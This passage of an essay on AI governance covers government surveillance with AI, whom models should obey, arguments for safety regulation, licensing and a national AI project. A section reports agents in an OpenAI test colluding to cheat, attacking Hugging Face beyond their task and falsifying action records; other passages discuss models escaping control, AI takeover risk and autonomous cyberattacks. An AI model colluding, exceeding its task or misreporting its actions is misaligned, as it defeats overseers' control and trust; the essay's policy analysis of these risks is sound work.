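| Twofold, with the lowest algorithmic figure in the interval | $7.9 billion | $2 billion |

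The American government could afford any of the 2030 figures. Prices might fall more slowly still, because models below a certain size may lose their general abilities, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. But describing a camera feed probably takes less ability than the agentic work Epoch has in mind. Another Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Patel's assumption therefore isn't extreme, though none of these figures comes from camera footage.

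Computing capacity is a more immediate obstacle. The scheme would use about 26 quadrillion tokens a month. In May 2026 Google was processing just over 3.2 quadrillion a month across all its products, according to its *I/O 2026* (2026), so no government could buy eight times that amount at the list price. This obstacle may not last long either. Google's volume had grown sevenfold in a year, and the same growth over another year would bring it to about 22 quadrillion.

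CBS News reported an estimate by the research firm IHS Markit that America had 70 million cameras in 2018, which would reduce Patel's first bill to $22 billion. Obtaining the footage would be harder. CBS also noted that businesses do much of the surveillance in America, so a federal agency would have to buy the footage from shops and landlords or compel them to hand it over, and then transmit and store it. Patel leaves out these costs and the cost of the notes the model would write about each frame.

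But a government could intimidate its opponents by monitoring only 100,000 cameras, outside newspapers, union halls and party offices, for about $32 million a year at Patel's starting price. So his estimate is a poor guide to when total surveillance will arrive, but he is right that a shortage of staff will no longer protect people from being watched.

### Open models and surveillance

If the leading companies all refused to help the government with mass surveillance, Patel thinks they would only delay it. He supposes that the best models of early 2027 could run it with their safeguards removed. By 2028 open models could do the same, and the government could use one of those instead. Open models currently trail closed ones by three to nine months, so the delay might be shorter than he expects. This is a problem for Howard's remedy, since open weights free the police as well as the public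 from needing a company's permission.

It also weakens the link between surveillance and safety rules, because a government that can download a suitable model doesn't need a licensing law to spy on people. The camera estimate is therefore a better argument for limiting what governments may do with AI, which Patel also wants, than for rejecting rules on developers. The tariff example shows more clearly what safety powers could add, because a regulator could decide which new models the public may use. Patel ranks mass surveillance only about tenth among the scariest things a government could do with control over the AI people use.

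### Whom an AI should obey

AI researchers use the word "alignment" to mean getting a system to follow someone's intentions. Patel points out that success would look like an army of extremely obedient employees, so it matters a great deal whose intentions they follow. The user, the developer, the law and the model's own sense of right and wrong may all conflict.

Patel wants models to be able to refuse, because some disasters would have happened if people had not refused. In his account, the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 because East German border guards would not shoot people trying to leave. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet nuclear early-warning station when its sensors reported five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not alerting his superiors. Patel thinks that if Petrov had alerted them, the Soviet Union would probably have retaliated and hundreds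 of millions of people would have died.

Only the guards clearly refused on moral grounds. Petrov doubted his instruments and turned out to be right, but an officer with worse judgement might have ignored a real attack. Each guard had to decide for himself, whereas a thousand copies of one model would tend to decide alike. One change in training could remove all their refusals, or a mistake could make them all refuse when they shouldn't.

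Anthropic partly shares Patel's view. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company says it wants its model to have good values, as a person can, while also being very good at its job. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer models that simply follow orders, which they take to be OpenAI's approach. These people fear that a model trained to have long-term goals may decide to subvert human oversight for the greater good. The commenter suspects that both kinds of model will end up with long-term goals, because users will give obedient models such goals in their instructions.

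Some people would leave these decisions to elected leaders. Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, argues that company executives should not set the terms on which the military operates. He says that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian. Patel agrees that the military shouldn't depend on a supplier that can cut it off, and says that as defence secretary he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms. The podcast host Rob Wiblin also accepts that the Pentagon could look for another supplier. But he thinks people in a democracy must be free to refuse work they oppose without the government crushing them for it.

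Patel likes Amodei's proposal that companies write different constitutions for their models and let users choose between them. That would suit a citizen looking for an adviser, but it would do little for someone facing a police robot, because the police would be the user and would choose the robot's constitution.

Another answer is that an AI should obey the law whoever gives the orders. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes designing agents to refuse illegal actions, but notes that the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. Legislators could write duties for them. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, also from the institute, raises the harder problem that laws always have gaps and clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Governments find gaps too. Patel's example is the PATRIOT Act, which permitted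 the collection of "relevant" records. The National Security Agency used that permission to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

### Limits built into the technology

Libertarians who share Patel's fear sometimes prefer engineering to law. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* argues that regulation is too slow for AI and dangerous in itself, and that people cannot trust any company or official to protect their liberties indefinitely. It draws on the cypherpunks, activists who promoted encryption as a defence against the state. One of them, Julian Assange, argued in 2012 that people need cryptographic tools they control themselves, because they cannot trust governments to follow their own stated policies.

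The messaging service Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, which means the company cannot hand over their contents. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who exposed the phone-records programme, advises designers to leave no "head that the state can point a gun at". Reason proposes that developers apply the same thinking to AI by training models to respect liberty.

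But training doesn't protect people the way encryption does. Signal's encryption stops even Signal from reading users' messages, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it. The state could retrain its own copy of a libertarian model, or pressure the developer to do it. Encryption also can't hide someone from a camera in the street.

Snowden adds that people should always be able to override an AI's decision. That would help someone whose application a computer had wrongly rejected, but it would also let an official override a model that refused to spy.

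### Wiblin's reply and Patel's concession

When safety advocates sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replies that this reduces a complicated question to a choice between more control and less, when what matters is how a government gets involved, on what terms and for what purpose. He could support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety, he argues, and still object without hypocrisy if the chief closed streets arbitrarily and demanded bribes to let people through.

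This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't fully answer Patel, who predicts that power over AI will attract corrupt fire chiefs. Cities can give real fire chiefs such powers partly because drivers notice a blocked street and courts can punish bribery. Hardly anyone would notice if a regulator pressured a developer over what its model tells people. Wiblin's position therefore depends on creating a regulator whose decisions outsiders can see and challenge.

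Patel concedes that no government will leave such a powerful technology unregulated, and that rules could help developers coordinate on safety. But he says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that would not tempt someone to seize control of a society run on AI. He would ban particular destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses of AI. Like Howard's proposal to regulate use, his approach leaves open what to do about a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

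Governments also have informal power over AI. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) says the United States already practises "off the books" regulation, in which the major AI companies keep national security officials informed of their progress. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House, which had no specific authority to block a release, asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* warns that such case-by-case permission stops companies from planning and enables corruption. This is a serious difficulty for Patel's argument, because if officials will use informal power anyway, a written law might restrain them by giving companies rules to hold them to.

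### Whether narrower definitions would help

A law can define "catastrophic risk" by listing particular harms. California's SB 53 limits the term to risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as expert-level weapons help or a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model does not kill or injure anyone by criticising tariffs, and an official would struggle to show that the criticism did $1 billion in damage. A model that refuses to spy because its developer trained it to refuse is not evading its developer's control. A general using the model could argue that it was evading its user's control, but he would still have to show a risk of harm large enough to meet the law's threshold.

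A narrow definition that lists known dangers leaves out unexpected ones, and a legislature that adds a broad phrase to catch them brings back the problem Patel describes. Officials also have to predict harm from test results that they may keep secret. A dishonest regulator could exaggerate what a model can do, even if the law precisely defines expert-level weapons help.

The power attached to a definition matters as much as its wording. An official who stretches a term in a disclosure law can demand an unnecessary report, but one who stretched the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act as introduced could stop a company's work.

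The Pentagon's case against Anthropic gives some evidence that courts can enforce narrowly worded limits in a law. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers under a law about adversaries in the supply chain and had violated the Constitution. Letting the defence secretary apply the law's designation to suppliers he found too arrogant to trust, she wrote, "would effectively gut that statutory requirement", according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). But a second designation, under a different law, stayed in force after her judgment.

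Courts also take time. The Pentagon applied the label in February, and Lin first blocked it in late March (Gold and Cole, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s effort to ‘punish’ Anthropic*). Anthropic said the label put contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars at risk. A smaller company might have given in before a judge ruled.

The Constitution may protect developers and their users even where a law is vague. Sunstein (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that restrictions on AI might raise First Amendment problems if they affect human speakers or readers. Banning a model because it criticises tariffs would affect everyone who wanted to read the criticism. But if a developer quietly retrained its model after a hint from an official, its users might never know there was anything to challenge.

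## The case for binding safety rules

Patel concedes that rules could help AI developers coordinate on safety, which is a large part of the case made by supporters of binding rules. They argue that even a well-meaning developer will take too many risks with a frontier model, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people and because a cautious company falls behind its rivals. They also think some disasters would be too large for a court to remedy afterwards.

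### Costs that fall on other people

Anderljung and Korinek argue that without guardrails, innovation will impose on society too many of what economists call externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A company that sells access to a model collects the revenue, but if a customer uses the model to make a pathogen, people who had no part in the sale may die.

Liability law can make a company pay for the damage it causes, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $200 billion could earn $3 billion by releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is bad for society. But the company can lose at most $200 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 billion. It should expect to profit even if the courts work perfectly and its managers know the exact risk. Compulsory insurance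 would help only until the damage exceeded what the insurer could pay.

The numbers are invented, but some developers now warn of damage on this scale. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, misaligned AI agents could take over huge numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

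### Why one careful company is not enough

Imagine only two companies build frontier models, and each can either take precautions or race. In the table, higher numbers are better, and company A's result comes first.

| | B takes precautions | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes precautions** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes precautions, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by taking precautions. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by taking precautions. So A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by taking precautions.

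Now suppose a law imposes a 2-point fine on any company that races. If its rival is careful, a company then gets 2 for racing and 3 for taking precautions. If its rival races, it gets −1 for racing and 0 for taking precautions. Both companies therefore take precautions, and both are better off than without the law. This is why a company can sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone.

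Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the leading developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory, and reported that none of them could risk slowing down alone.

Anthropic's behaviour fits the table fairly well. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. A company that would accept a stricter rule if its rivals had to follow it too would behave like this, but Anthropic may also have chosen 14 days because it was convenient.

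David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, rejects the whole argument. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a September post in which he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He thinks their two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and can do so whenever they like. He also thinks caution is good business, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack would bring enormous lawsuits.

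If he is right about customers, the 4 in the table is too high. If racing against a careful rival brought only 2, each company would do best to be careful as long as it expected the other to be. The companies would then need a way to check on each other, such as outside inspectors, but not necessarily a law.

The duopoly he describes is less secure than he suggests, though. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Competitors who agree on how fast to develop their products may also break antitrust law. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece that takes Sacks's side, treats such talks as a violation unless the government is involved. Each company could still slow down without an agreement, but it would be left with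 nothing if the other raced.

### Harms that no court can undo

Damages can't bring back people who die in a pandemic, although they can pay to rebuild a computer network. Anderljung and Korinek add reasons for acting before a model's release: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, users keep finding ways around safeguards, and models spread. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, people posted them on public websites within a week, and no later court judgment could have recalled the copies.

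The threat of a lawsuit affects companies' behaviour before any harm occurs, and Sacks would rely on it. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that a company that complied with AI law should still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused. Europe already has the AI Act and will add strict product liability rules on 9 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

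Rules can also be hard to undo. Anderljung and Korinek warn that governments that act too early may lock in the wrong requirements, and that burdensome rules could hold back safety research.

### From licences to mandatory testing

The modern proposals begin with the white paper Howard attacked, which Anderljung and Korinek wrote with 22 others in July 2023. Under its proposals, a government could require developers to register and report their activities. Regulators could demand information, inspect sites and order audits. If a company broke the safety standards, they could name it publicly, fine it or, in the worst cases, bar it from the market.

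The strongest power would be licensing. It might have to cover development as well as release, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use their own models internally. The paper compares this with the special certificates that experimental aircraft need and the registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. It reserves licensing for the riskiest activities, where other methods look inadequate, and says that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

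Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. The company had learned from its own voluntary safety rules that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of the compliance work to things that hardly matter and still miss some of the biggest risks. By June 2026, when he published the essay, he thought the dangers were clear enough to go further than disclosure. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws.

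His June plan would make independent testing compulsory in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency or private organisations it authorised would do the testing. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied the essay. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes.

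On an honest reading, an official could not use this power to block a model for criticising tariffs, because persuasion isn't one of the four areas. The plan also gave the government no veto over training or over a developer's internal use of a model.

### From testing to pacing

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison counts 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter would have given governments no new powers. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the request was to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

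Amodei went further in September. He asked developers to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. He also asked governments to help companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the pace of development. His long-term goal is an agreement that includes authoritarian countries.

On 30 November he set out principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News, developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. If testing showed an unacceptable risk, officials could follow a set procedure to stop the training, internal use or release. They could also stop a company whose security and safety standards had fallen behind its models' abilities. Evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees. After a large jump in ability, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new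 model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.

The biggest change since June is that the new powers would cover training and internal use as well as release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a veto that applied only at release would have come too late. But the new powers would also apply to a company's research, where the public can see much less of what a regulator is doing.

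An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits would use up less than half a year of that lead, because a company could keep selling the model and training by other means. Amodei relies on tighter chip export controls to protect the lead.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. thezvi supports testing and risk reports but doubts they would force a company to do anything. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Sanders would ban superintelligence, thinks slowing development is not enough. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because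 an authoritarian state might then build such systems first.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best public evidence about loss of control comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

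OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and began trying to cheat together, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, always on a small scale.

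The agents plainly acted against OpenAI's intentions, but this was not full loss of control, since most of the activity had stopped within a week. The case is still alarming because nobody had told the agents to cooperate, and together they did things that none could have done alone.

METR's investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data was missing some of the communication. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes it.

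The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so it cannot show whether a law would have prevented the attack. Better separation between the agents might have been enough to prevent it. The report is more useful on access. OpenAI invited the investigators in and could have refused. METR admits that worry about discouraging other developers from issuing such invitations affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry. The case therefore supports compulsory outside scrutiny more directly than a government veto.

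### The British cyber-range results

In December 2026 AISI, the British institute, published results from a test called Zero Energy, in which models had to gain administrative control of a simulated company's research systems without human help. AISI had spent five months building the company's network, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

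OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an equipment fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

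Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. One important Windows protection was switched off. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed, and human guidance or a larger budget might have improved the results.

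Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could escape a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre recommended that organisations under threat fix flaws within hours, disconnect old systems that nobody can protect, and practise responding to attacks.

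The test is strong evidence that the danger has grown, but it doesn't show that a veto is the right response. It does support testing before release, because even the people who built the network misjudged what the next models could do. A veto would give defenders some time, but only until open models caught up.

### Imposing risks without consent

Supporters of regulation can also appeal to liberty. A customer accepts some risk when she signs up for an AI service, but a virus engineered with AI could also kill her neighbour, who never agreed to any risk. Times Leader's *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. If he is even roughly right, a few companies are risking everyone's life, and no outsider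 can order them to stop.

On the republican view of freedom, a developer that alone decides whether to run a dangerous experiment dominates everyone the experiment could harm, even if it turns out well. Someone who cares only about non-interference can reach a similar conclusion, since nothing interferes with a person more than killing her.

Supporters of AI rules want developers to be in the same position as drivers, who put pedestrians at risk without tyrannising them. Drivers need a licence, have to obey traffic laws and usually have to carry insurance, and pedestrians can vote on those laws. These controls are a reply to the objection that people impose risks on strangers all the time. But we don't ban driving just because the risk isn't zero, so the argument justifies public control over grave risks while leaving open how much risk the public should accept.

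A law passed in Washington would give Americans some say over these risks, but a frontier model could also harm people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote in American elections. A regulator who approved a dangerous model would also impose the risk, along with the developer. Amodei writes that AI cannot safely be left entirely to companies or to governments, and his June essay also proposes limits on the state's use of AI.

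### Who could afford to comply

Sacks has called Anthropic's policy "regulatory capture" since at least October 2025. By August 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), he was calling its plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He expects tests to delay every new model while China catches up. He also argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that only big developers can absorb. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, quotes him as saying that such rules do "not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

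Anthropic's June plan would exempt most of those models. It would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. No fixed compute threshold would protect small firms for long, so their exemption would depend mainly on the financial tests. A startup with $50 million in sales and a modest research budget could train a model of any size without having to comply.

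Sacks's point is stronger for companies just above the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.1% at one earning $20 billion. A new developer that raised enough to spend $1 billion on research would also be subject to the rules before earning anything. Companies near the threshold might choose to stay below it.

Exempting small firms also exempts any dangerous models they build. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less compute over time, and proposes reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do. Thresholds based on capability would target dangerous models more directly, but they could also cover small firms that the present thresholds exempt.

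The charge of regulatory capture is strongest for open-weight models. Townhall argues that the company most exposed would be Meta, whose open models compete with Anthropic's closed ones. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for audits, but it would have difficulty passing them. Because the safeguards on open models are so easy to remove, a regulator might approve a closed model and refuse an equally capable open one. Willison notes that Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A release veto could still block the most capable ones, which would benefit Anthropic commercially.

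### Whether self-interested warnings can be true

Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies begging the government to regulate them looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. It is reasonable to suspect the companies' motives and check their claims, but a self-interested motive is not evidence that a claim is false. A company can gain from a rule that is also needed, just as a maker of smoke alarms gains from fire regulations.

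People can check part of this argument without trusting Anthropic. AISI is a government body, and the models that it tested and that METR investigated belong to OpenAI. Those findings make the danger more credible, but they help less in judging Anthropic's remedy, whose details the company's interests could shape.

Some of Anthropic's conduct is also hard to explain as a simple attempt at regulatory capture. In November Amodei asked for existing liability to remain, although critics had expected the company to seek protection from lawsuits in exchange for regulation. Anthropic also delayed a model two months after TechRadar complained in September that no developer had named one it would delay. The company says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. None of this proves good faith, since a reputation for caution also helps the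 company recruit.

The choice of evaluators gives more reason for concern. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Townhall adds that a new agency's expert advisers would come from non-profits that Anthropic's investors fund. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Under Anthropic's June plan, each developer would hire its own evaluator, giving the evaluator a reason to please its client. A law could avoid this by having an agency assign the evaluators and charge the developers for them. Anderljung and Korinek suggest further precautions, such as making officials wait before taking jobs at companies they regulated.

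## The argument over a single national or international AI project

Most supporters of binding rules would leave frontier AI to several private developers overseen by a regulator. Others think that would be too slow or too weak, and want a single project under public authority to build the most advanced AI. Only that project could then build frontier models, though it might still share them widely.

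### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single national project in June 2024. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he calls it "an insane proposition" that the American government will let a startup develop superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). He compares this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

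He worries most about theft of the weights, and doubts that a private company could withstand full-scale Chinese espionage. Keeping spies out would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and guarded data centres, and he thinks only a government can provide all of that. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company had yet reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

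A single project could also decide to give up part of its lead to work on safety, whereas rival companies would have to agree to do so. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for the most dangerous period. He imagines officials learning that safety tests look ambiguous and that China has stolen the weights. They would have to decide at once whether to delay the next training run by three months. He isn't confident that a government would decide well, but he trusts startups less.

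His last argument is about authority. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. Americans already trust one chain of command with nuclear weapons, and nobody proposes giving companies nuclear weapons as a check on it.

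In the project he has in mind, the companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, without becoming a government department. Later they could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. He presents this mainly as a forecast, and expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

### Thompson's argument and Patel's replies

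The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a related argument in March 2026, during the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson replied that if a private company built such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, "the U.S. would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber 2026). He thinks relations between states ultimately depend on power. America can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He argues that AI of similar importance would also affect what America is free to do.

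According to Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Thompson also makes the democratic argument that voters elected the government but nobody elected Amodei. *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, from Thompson's newsletter Stratechery, calls Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position intolerable.

The sentence about destroying the company describes what a government would want to do, which doesn't make it right. It is also a better argument for public authority over AI than for a merger. The Pentagon could keep control of its weapons while buying AI from five competing companies, much as it buys aircraft from several manufacturers.

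Dwarkesh Patel answers Thompson and Aschenbrenner together. He agrees that it is crazy to entrust this technology to private companies, but he sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better. He also rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that a bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialisation, which transformed the whole economy. He says Thompson's logic would have let governments during the industrial revolution requisition any factory and ruin any manufacturer who refused their terms. Industrialisation also led to chemical weapons and aerial bombing, and free societies regulated those weapons without taking over industry as a whole.

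The comparison with industrialisation is a good reply to anyone who thinks the state must control all of AI because some of its uses are military, but it is weaker on timing. Industrialisation took generations, so governments had time to restrict new weapons after they appeared. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, which would leave no time for that.

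Patel also points out that Anthropic has about half a dozen competitors, so the Pentagon could sign a contract with one of them. This works as long as the companies have similar capabilities and at least one accepts the military's terms. If one company automated its research and pulled far ahead, the government could no longer get a comparable model from a competitor. Patel accepts that no government would let the only maker of nuclear weapons veto their use.

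### Racing

In a December 2024 analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, since there would be only one, but they think the gain may be modest. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

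A single project could lengthen or shorten America's lead over China. Pooling the West's computers might speed up development now, and the bigger lead could make a pause possible at the most dangerous moment. But the project would probably be more bureaucratic, and China might merge its own developers in response. Suppose America is nine months ahead and gains four months by pooling its computers. If bureaucracy slows it by two months and China gains three from its own merger, America's lead falls to eight months.

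China might also try to slow America down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

### Security of the weights

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. Some critics of Forethought's analysis think this matters more than Hadshar and Davidson allow, because a thief seeking frontier weights needs to breach only the weakest project. If a merged project had a 30% chance of having its weights stolen and three separate projects each had a 15% chance, the chance of at least one theft among the three would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, assuming the risks are independent. Each of the three would have to cut its risk to about 11% to match the merged project.

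Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government could give several companies the same protection, or require them to pay for it. A single project would also be a more tempting target for foreign spies, who might attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to protect weights better against terrorists and weaker states than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

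Merging the companies would leave some weaknesses in place. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a national project might work, warns that a project built with today's supply chain could have Chinese "trojan horses" inside its data centres. Moving that supply chain to America would take years.

### Why Forethought leans against a merger

Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that a single project would concentrate power. They argue that it would escape the scrutiny of rivals and have more resources than any separate developer, and that a president could involve himself much more in one AI project than in five.

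Good design could reduce the problem. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and Congress could forbid it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. But such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling its best model loses customers to a rival, but a project without rivals would lose much less by stopping.

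They are very unsure of their verdict against a merger and list the ways they could be wrong. A merger would look better if the government could secure one project but not several, if it couldn't regulate rival companies, or if China didn't speed up in response. It would also look better if someone designed a project that reliably shared its models and resisted a coup. If a merger were coming anyway, it would make sense to start early on a good version. They doubt that one is coming anyway, because government can work closely with several contractors and the AI market may be large enough to pay for more than one developer.

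Their judgement also depends on how likely AI is to take over. They put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, and admit that this is lower than many people's estimates. They think a merger would not reduce it much.

Whether a merger lowers the total risk depends partly on how likely AI takeover is without one. Suppose, as an invented example, that with several projects there is an 8% chance of AI takeover and a 4% chance of permanent dictatorship. A merger cuts the first risk by an eighth, to 7%, and doubles the second to 8%. The total rises from 12% to 15%, so the merger is a mistake if both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of takeover starts at 40%, the same proportional cut lowers it to 35%, and the total falls from 44% to 43%. Someone who thinks takeover is more likely can therefore favour a merger while agreeing with Forethought about everything else.

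Critics add that each extra project creates another chance of a fatal mistake. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of building a system that escaped control and could not be stopped, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

But the risks are unlikely to be independent, because companies use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. Rivals can also learn from each other. If one company showed that a common training method produces dangerous systems, the others could stop using it, whereas a single project might have continued. Such learning helps more with dangers that appear early, in systems people can still control, than with irreversible mistakes.

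Hadshar and Davidson made their estimate before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack is a reason to take misaligned AI more seriously, but it doesn't clearly favour a merger. Hugging Face, as an independent company, was free to publish what had happened. If a secret government project had a similar accident inside its own network, the public might never hear of it.

### How a few people could escape ordinary checks

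Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, uses the Manhattan Project to illustrate how many people's cooperation AI could make unnecessary. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A group with a large enough AI workforce could attempt something on that scale without having to persuade that many people that it was a good idea.

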